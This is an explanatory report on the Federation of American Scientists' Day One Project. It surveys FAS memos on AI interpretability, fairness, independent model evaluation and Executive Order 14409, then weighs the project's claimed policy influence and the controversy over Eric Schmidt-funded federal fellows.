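The memo proposes supporting interpretability research without creating a new agency. A White House council would first name interpretability a priority in the national AI research plan. The budget office could then tell agencies to follow the plan, and the agencies would ask Congress for money for grants, prizes and other incentives. Agencies would also sign agreements with companies and research groups to look for weaknesses in AI systems used for national security and try to fix them.

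The third recommendation was for federal buyers to prefer more interpretable models, especially where mistakes could have serious consequences. They might do this by counting a lack of understanding as part of a model's price. The author admitted that there was no agreed way to rank models by how well people understood them, and proposed that NIST start work on measurements, while warning that it might be too early. Without a ranking, the preference would be hard to apply, and vendors might compete to write the most persuasive explanations. The author also acknowledged that some researchers doubted interpretability would work, and recommended other kinds of testing and control alongside it.

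### Memos on trust and fairness

FAS's next large AI program returned to harms that people had already reported. FAS and the Kapor Foundation planned it as a two-year effort on fair and trustworthy "AI futures". *Policy Sprint*, the call for proposals due by November 20, 2025, asked authors to document a specific harm and name the federal, state, local, tribal or territorial officials who could address it. FAS offered $2,000 per finished memo, $500 more than in its 2024 sprint on AI legislation.

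FAS introduced SOURCE CODE, a set of ten memos, on June 8, 2026, in *Americans Would Trust AI More If Fairness Was Guaranteed*. Several authors wanted governments to set conditions before using AI. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari proposed using government purchasing to require fairness and transparency, and JB Branch proposed similar safeguards for schools. Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch asked state leaders to decide whether AI was appropriate before working out how to use it. Jon Peha wrote about police reports drafted by AI.

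Other authors wanted to give more power to people affected by AI. Anna Lenhart proposed formal representatives for people subject to important automated decisions. Y. Tony Yang wanted nurses to lead audits of AI in Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Liza Paudel proposed enforceable agreements between data center developers and local communities. Ziwei Qi, Tatiana Lin and Ayokunle Olagoke asked governments to check how AI would affect rural areas. Wilneida Negrón wanted stronger rules on pay systems that rely on worker surveillance. Gaurav Laroia and Charlotte Slaiman argued that legal settlements with technology companies should do more than collect fines.

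FAS's accompanying essay, *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026), gave examples of earlier failures, including a Michigan system for detecting fraud in unemployment claims that was wrong in 85 percent of the cases it flagged. The essay argued that officials could rebuild trust through procedures such as purchasing rules, public consultation and legal remedies, but the evidence for this is limited. It cites a Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, which does not show that an audit or a purchasing rule would reassure them. An agency could also follow every procedure and still use a harmful system.

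FAS did not use the Day One label consistently in 2026. The SOURCE CODE articles are headed "Emerging Technology", but the Day One Project's web page displays the ten memos. The two testing proposals from that autumn also have that heading and no Day One label. They follow the project's usual format, but it is unclear whether FAS counts them as Day One memos.

### The evaluation clearinghouse

AI developers test their own models or choose the outside firms that do it. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh compared this to letting carmakers grade their own crash tests. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, which FAS published on September 28, 2026, they proposed a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Developers would pay into a common system, so auditors would not depend on pleasing the companies they examined.

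The fees would be opt-in, however, so a company with something to hide might stay out. The authors also argued that recent Supreme Court decisions had made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, so they wanted private auditors to do the testing. But a federal body would still decide who could be an auditor and which companies each one examined, and political pressure could influence those decisions.

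### The proposal to change Executive Order 14409

Mingyan (Iris) Liu wrote about tests that the government itself controls. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals with AI models that have advanced cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its two goals as faster innovation and better security. The process has four steps:

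1. The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA develop a classified test of cyber abilities, in consultation with NIST and White House officials.
2. The NSA director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer releases it first to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

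Developers take part voluntarily, and the order does not let the government approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, which FAS published on October 9, 2026, Liu objected that the NSA helps set the test and then decides alone which models meet the threshold. If it wrongly classifies a harmless model as dangerous, the developer loses time and money, and if it classifies a dangerous model as harmless, that model goes out without safeguards. Nobody outside the process has the access needed to catch either error. Developers cannot see the test or check that the NSA treats their competitors the same way, so they may decide not to take part.

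Liu proposed using federally funded research and development centers, which contractors run and federal agencies support. The candidates included MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The Defense Department would assign a model to one of these centers, whose staff would test it on an isolated system. For each threshold, they would report that the model exceeded it, that it fell short, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA director would still make the decision, but with a written record from outside the agency. The government already handles cloud services in a similar way, with independent assessors examining them and agency officials deciding whether to accept the risk.

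Liu estimated the cost at $30–75 million in the first year, for facilities, hiring and computing, and $20–50 million a year after that. This would pay for 38 to 58 staff and an initial 15 to 30 evaluations a year, or about $1–5 million per evaluation in the first year. Liu presented these as rough planning figures because the Defense Department does not publish how it divides staff among the centers. A one-year pilot would cost less. Liu did not make clear whether the centers would do their testing before or during the 30-day period.

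The most serious objection is that the centers depend on the government, even though they are independent of AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes them as "dependent on federal support" and required to have a long-term relationship with their sponsoring agency. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors Liu's candidate centers. They might well catch a technical mistake but could be reluctant to challenge a conclusion their sponsor wanted. Liu conceded that they were "not perfectly insulated" but argued that they would still be an improvement. CAISI was the obvious civilian alternative, but Liu thought it had too few staff to meet the deadline, and it was not part of the national security agencies that the order put in charge.

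Another FAS proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, might reduce this problem. It calls for a new federally funded center at the Commerce Department to evaluate models and develop standards. The center would still depend on federal money, but not on the Defense Department.

Liu also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage. A company would have to show that it could protect the model, record how it was used, and provide a security benefit in proportion to what the company gained. It could not be chosen because of its business ties to the developer. Liu put the cost at $2.5 million, plus less than $1 million a year for updates. As a warning, Liu cited a CISA partnership with industry that began in 2021 without clear membership rules. CISA's advisory committee later asked the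 agency to explain how companies could join.

The government's plans were changing as Liu wrote. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the new process were confidential. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the White House had announced another executive order and an agreement with industry on September 29. Liu's memo, published ten days after that announcement, deals only with the June order. On October 13, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not released its framework and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The secrecy supports Liu's case for published criteria but also makes it hard to know how well the proposed changes would fit.

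### FAS's own comments on AI

Unlike a memo, a formal comment states FAS's own position. It responds to an agency's request for the public's views, and the agency chooses the subject and sets the deadline. Correa (2025), for example, wrote to the director of OSTP that December in response to a request for ideas on improving American science.

Comments on draft rules can be much more technical than memos. In *FAS Comment RE*, a 2026 response to proposed rules for federal grants, FAS staff went through individual provisions and suggested replacement wording. They also argued that the budget office had failed to count important costs. Unlike with a memo, an agency that ignores a serious comment of this kind risks losing in court.

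FAS's main comment on AI answered a more open-ended request from OSTP, which in February 2025 asked for advice on the administration's forthcoming AI Action Plan. FAS combined staff recommendations with ideas from the Day One Project and called for more AI research, wider adoption, better security and stronger government institutions. It also recommended shared tools and standard tests for interpretability.

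On March 6, 2025, FAS and 16 other organizations sent a letter to OSTP and the budget office about the public lists that agencies keep of their AI systems. The budget office was about to revise its instructions for the lists, and the groups asked it to keep requiring the same level of detail. The lists had grown to more than 1,700 uses by the end of 2024. The Department of Homeland Security reported 158 active uses, classified 29 as high-risk, and described safeguards for 24 of those.

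FAS published another response when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. It welcomed the sections on interpretability, research and national security, but opposed restricting AI funding for states whose rules might interfere with it. It also objected to removing references to diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risks. The plan directed agencies to buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias", a term that FAS warned had no standard definition. FAS added that even the parts it supported would need money, staff and deadlines, while the administration was cutting budgets and personnel across the government.

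## How much has the project influenced federal AI policy?

The project's best-supported success is helping to create a health research agency, though its memo was one of several influences. On AI, FAS has backed ideas that also appeared in bills and White House guidance, but the evidence does not show that a Day One memo led to any of them. People linked to the project reached senior posts in the Biden administration. FAS also paid the salaries of some federal officials, which led to a dispute about one of its donors, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt.

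### The $2.6 billion claim

In early 2025, the project said on its page *Democratizing the policymaking process* that it and its contributors had "inspired" more than $2.6 billion in federal investment, eight federal initiatives and four executive actions. The page did not list them, and "inspired" could describe a memo that officials copied or one that argued for something they already planned to do.

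The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) probably accounts for nearly all the money. The first success Correa cited in the March 2024 FAS essay was a memo in which Michael Stebbins and Geoffrey Ling made the case for the agency. Correa put its funding at more than $2.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (2023) lists matching amounts of $1 billion for fiscal year 2022 and $1.5 billion for 2023. If FAS counted all of it, ARPA-H makes up about 96 percent of the total, and everything else comes to roughly $100 million. ARPA-H pays for some AI work, including a program on diagnosing rare diseases, but its field is medicine.

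Correa's other examples are more modest. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed "focused research organizations", and philanthropies have since paid for a network of them. Lauren Shum wrote about lead pollution from aviation fuel, which the Environmental Protection Agency formally found to be a danger in October 2023. Correa claimed only that Shum's memo laid some of the groundwork. Mark Lemley and Orly Lobel proposed banning agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor, which Correa called "partially implemented".

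None of these is about AI. Correa praised a memo on an AI center to reduce disparities in maternal health as an example of good work, but did not say that anyone had adopted it.

### Where ARPA-H came from

In a press notice announcing Ling's testimony before Congress, FAS wrote that Ling "first called for" the agency in the Day One memo. The idea predates the memo. Senior staff in the first Trump administration discussed it in June 2017, according to Advisory Board's *Biden's 'DARPA for health' has bipartisan support* (2021). The Suzanne Wright Foundation, a pancreatic cancer charity, campaigned for such an agency under the name HARPA. Axios' *The pitch for a health DARPA* identifies Bob Wright, a former head of NBC, as the main force behind the proposal. Wright had recruited Ling, who used to run DARPA's biology office, to design the agency and perhaps lead it.

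Biden was promoting the idea by August 2019, five months before the Day One Project launched. Stebbins also worked on the Biden campaign to get the agency created, according to the Milken Institute's *Michael Stebbins* page. The idea therefore had a route to Biden outside the project, and it is hard to tell how much the memo added.

The best outside evidence that the Day One Project had some influence on the creation of ARPA-H is one sentence in an opinion article by two academics, *An ARPA for Health Research* (Sampat and Cook-Deegan, 2021). The article traces the proposal to patient groups such as the Wright foundation, and says it reached the presidential agenda "in part" through proposals channeled through the Day One Project. It does not describe how this happened. ARPA-H's official history, *Our Story*, credits scientists, policymakers and nonprofits who began proposing the agency between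 2017 and 2020, but names none of them.

The memo itself, FAS's *Creating the Health Advanced Research Projects Agency (HARPA)*, can be compared with what Congress and the administration did.

| | Memo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the first year | At least $100 million | $1 billion |
| Money in the second year | At least $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| Place in government | In the health department, with a chain of command separate from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Inside NIH, with a director who reports to the health secretary |
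| Legal route | A new law, or money in the annual budget without one | Money in March 2022, then a law in December |
| Way of working | Temporary program managers and contracts with milestones | The same |

The memo's proposal closely matches the agency in places, but the way of working comes from DARPA, so almost any proposal for a "DARPA for health" would have included it. Biden asked Congress for $6.5 billion, 65 times the memo's first-year minimum, although the memo called for spending to reach several billion dollars a year eventually. The agency's placement was a compromise between a House bill that would have kept it out of NIH and a Senate bill that would have put it there.

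The project also had an ally in the White House in OSTP director Eric Lander, who had signed its 2020 op-ed. In June 2021, Lander presented the plan to NIH's advisers, as The Cancer Letter reported in *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*.

### AI memos and later federal action

The closest match between an AI memo and a bill is the proposal for a NIST foundation, but the bill came first. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act on June 7, 2024. FAS published Srdanovic's memo in the last week of that month. Drafts could have reached congressional staff earlier, since FAS had planned to start work with its authors in April, but neither text shows any sign of that. Srdanovic asks Congress to authorize a foundation without mentioning the existing bill.

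The idea of a foundation for NIST had been around for some time. Srdanovic quoted a 2019 report in which NIST had written about the advantages of foundations. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, recommended one for NIST in *To Do* on June 4, 2024, and the Institute for Progress published its own paper the same month.

FAS publicly supported the bill. The summary on the House Science Committee Democrats' page *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (2024) quotes Correa commending Stevens for introducing it. The list of supporters also includes four former NIST directors, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce, Tom Kalil and Eric Schmidt. With that many backers, the effect of any one is probably small.

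*NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support its Role* (Langevin, 2024), written by FAS staff, mentions Srdanovic's memo, the Institute for Progress report and the EPIC Act as signs that the idea was gaining support. It does not claim that FAS started the bill or that any of the three led to another.

Senators from both parties introduced a companion bill that July, according to the Office of Senator Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Create Foundation* (2024). Congress did not pass it before the term ended, and the sponsors reintroduced it on April 1, 2025. The Office of Senator Coons' *Senator Coons, colleagues introduce bipartisan, bicameral bill to create foundation* (2025) includes Google in its new list of supporters but not FAS, perhaps only because nobody asked FAS to renew its endorsement.

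The timing is more consistent with FAS influence in the case of CAISI, which an FAS fellow proposed expanding in June 2025. A year later, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Obernolte had been working with Stevens on the NIST foundation bill since 2024, and the Institute for Progress was also arguing for a stronger CAISI. The fellow also proposed much more than putting the center into law.

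The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, about six weeks after the fellows' memos. The plan and the memos overlapped on interpretability and national security, but six weeks left little time for the memos to affect the plan. If FAS influenced the section on interpretability at all, it more likely did so through its earlier response to OSTP's request for advice. Interpretability was also a well-known research field with many supporters, so its appearance in the plan is weak evidence of FAS's influence.

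FAS got what it asked for in its joint letter of March 2025 on agencies' public lists of AI systems. The White House budget office (OMB) told agencies in its revised instructions to continue updating their lists every year. This is a better match than the Action Plan because the request was specific. But the letter was not a Day One memo, and its signatories were defending a practice that they traced to an executive order from Trump's first term. The administration might have kept the lists anyway.

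### From the leadership council to the White House

Two members of the project's leadership council ran OSTP under Biden, first Lander and then Arati Prabhakar. Lander had already co-chaired Obama's council of science advisers, and Prabhakar had led both NIST and DARPA, so both would have been obvious candidates without the Day One Project. Their appointments are therefore weak evidence that the project helped anyone into government, but they do show that its proposals had a sympathetic reader at the top of the office.

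Prabhakar had also co-written the project's March 2021 memo on a research agency for labor, and is the clearest case of a memo author who later took a senior federal post. Stebbins, by contrast, wrote for the project after leaving the Obama White House.

FAS's own leaders also had government connections. Ali Nouri left his post as FAS president to join the Biden administration, and Biden appointed FAS board chair Gilman Louie to the president's Intelligence Advisory Board in May 2022, according to InfluenceWatch. Such connections make it easier to get a meeting, but what officials did afterward is much harder to document.

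### How FAS places people in federal agencies

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets a federal agency borrow an expert from a university, a nonprofit, or a state, local or tribal government for a limited period. The home organization may pay the salary, so the expert may cost the agency little or nothing. The two organizations sign an agreement covering the assignment's goals, pay, supervision and applicable conflict-of-interest laws. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*, the arrangement appeals to candidates because they can try public service without giving up their careers elsewhere.

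FAS's Talent Hub uses these assignments for its Impact Fellowship, which began in March 2021. According to FAS's *I've always been around people who make a living by caring*, the first fellow was John Whitmer, who worked for the director of the Education Department's research institute. On its *People are Policy* page, FAS invited agencies to request fellows whose positions FAS would fund in full or in part.

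According to FAS's *Impact Fellowship FAQ* (2023), FAS screens applicants, interviews some of them and sends the agency a list of finalists. The agency then holds its own interviews and picks one finalist. Most fellows stay for a year, typically as FAS contractors. More than 20 donors contribute to the pool that funds the fellowships.

FAS reported ten placements through the program in 2021 and had made 50 by June 2023, according to tax filing data on Impala's *Federation of American Scientists* page. Alongside private donors, the Agriculture Department funded FAS, giving it the largest federal grant in its history to run a fellowship on food systems.

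AI was a small part of this work, judging by the positions FAS has described. One early fellow worked on immigration policy and AI at US Citizenship and Immigration Services. At least six worked on clean energy at the Energy Department, and others worked on education or government hiring.

### The dispute over Eric Schmidt's money

Schmidt Futures was one of the fellowship's donors, and Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. Schmidt Futures was legally a company, so it could not sponsor IPA assignments, but it could give money to FAS, which could sponsor them.

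In March 2022, Politico reported that Schmidt's organization had indirectly paid two OSTP employees. More than a dozen people in the office had been associates of Schmidt, according to Becker's Hospital Review's summary of the investigation, *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office*. One of the two employees, former Biden adviser Marc Aidinoff, spent six weeks at OSTP as an FAS fellow. He then became its acting chief of staff, and the fellowship ended. OSTP's lawyers had urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt Futures (Winters, 2022, *Playing Both Sides*).

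Rachel Wallace, OSTP's former general counsel, filed a whistleblower complaint. She told Politico that the legal team had become "increasingly concerned" about the influence Schmidt Futures could have through staff with financial ties to it. The Daily Beast reported that the White House defended the relationship.

On the day the article appeared, Schmidt Futures denied any undue influence. Its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) said that it was one of 20 contributors to a fund managed by a neutral party and that it had no control over appointments or policies. The statement added that OSTP made its own decisions about both, and that for more than 25 years the government had relied on pooled philanthropic money to fund staff.

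In August 2021, however, an OSTP official wrote in an internal email that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff. If so, officials knew which donor was funding a particular person, and the pool was less anonymous than it sounded. But the email describes the government looking for money, and does not show that Schmidt Futures chose Aidinoff or told him what to do.

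In December 2022, Politico reported that Schmidt had helped pay more than two dozen officials through FAS. These fellows worked in many parts of the government, including the departments of Energy, Education and Transportation, and other donors also contributed to their salaries. The Washington Times (2022) incorrectly reported that all the jobs were in the White House and that Schmidt Futures alone paid the salaries.

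FAS and Schmidt Futures replied that no funder provided more than 30 percent of the money, according to InfluenceWatch. That rules out majority control, but one donor could still have given far more than the others. With 20 donors, for example, a donor near the limit would be giving six times an equal share. Schmidt Futures also acknowledged that it helped attract other donors, so it may have been more important to the project than its share of the funding suggests. FAS also argued that donors were separated from hiring because they paid into a pool and agencies made the final choice. However, FAS decided which finalists an agency saw.

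*Working the Refs*, an investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, went further. It counted at least 24 fellows and argued that Schmidt was using FAS to advance his financial interests. Its evidence included a fellow at the General Services Administration who also worked for Schmidt Futures and whose name disappeared from the FAS website within days of Politico's March article. The group suspected concealment, although FAS later removed another fellow who had no known connection to Schmidt.

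The group also compared Day One proposals with policies that Schmidt or Schmidt Futures backed. One proposal was for a Commerce Department unit on the bioeconomy, and Schmidt Futures later recommended something very similar. Another was for a technology investment fund of $5 billion a year for ten years, which resembled a private fund that Schmidt supported. These comparisons show that the project and one of its main donors wanted similar things, but not that Schmidt dictated the proposals. The proposals also could not benefit anyone until the government acted on them.

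Schmidt had a more direct way to influence AI policy as chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body that advised Congress and the president from 2018 to 2021. Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, criticized the commission for promoting AI spending while doing little to protect people from harm. The commission boasted that its work had inspired hundreds of bills, some of which had become law. Even if it exaggerated, the commission had an official mandate to recommend AI legislation, which an FAS fellow on a one-year assignment did not.

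### The Senate inquiries

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, took up the matter in a January 10, 2023 letter to Prabhakar at OSTP, who had sat on the Day One Project's leadership council. He asked for the names and duties of everyone at OSTP on an IPA assignment, the agreements covering them, and all communications with FAS and Schmidt Futures, and gave OSTP two weeks to answer (Office of Senator Grassley, 2023). Grassley also pointed to Schmidt's stakes in AI companies such as Rebellion Defense and Abacus.AI.

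Grassley relied mainly on Politico's reporting for the facts about FAS. His letter raises possible conflicts of interest but does not identify any decision that a fellow changed to benefit Schmidt.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened a broader inquiry in 2024. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and the White House announced in April 2024 that the agencies had finished them on time after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that outside fellows had done some of the work. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* lists requests to the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department, the National Science Foundation and the FTC, with answers due by July 15.

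Cruz cited Schmidt's funding of OSTP staff as a precedent, along with a separate group of AI fellows supported by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The announcement does not name FAS, and its argument from the hiring figures is weak because agencies could have given many of the tasks to existing staff.

There was better evidence for Cruz's complaint about poor records. The Government Accountability Office had told Congress in 2022 that the federal personnel office lacked complete and accurate data on IPA assignments, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The personnel office did not know how often agencies used them, so it probably did not know how many of the people writing AI policy were on an outside payroll.
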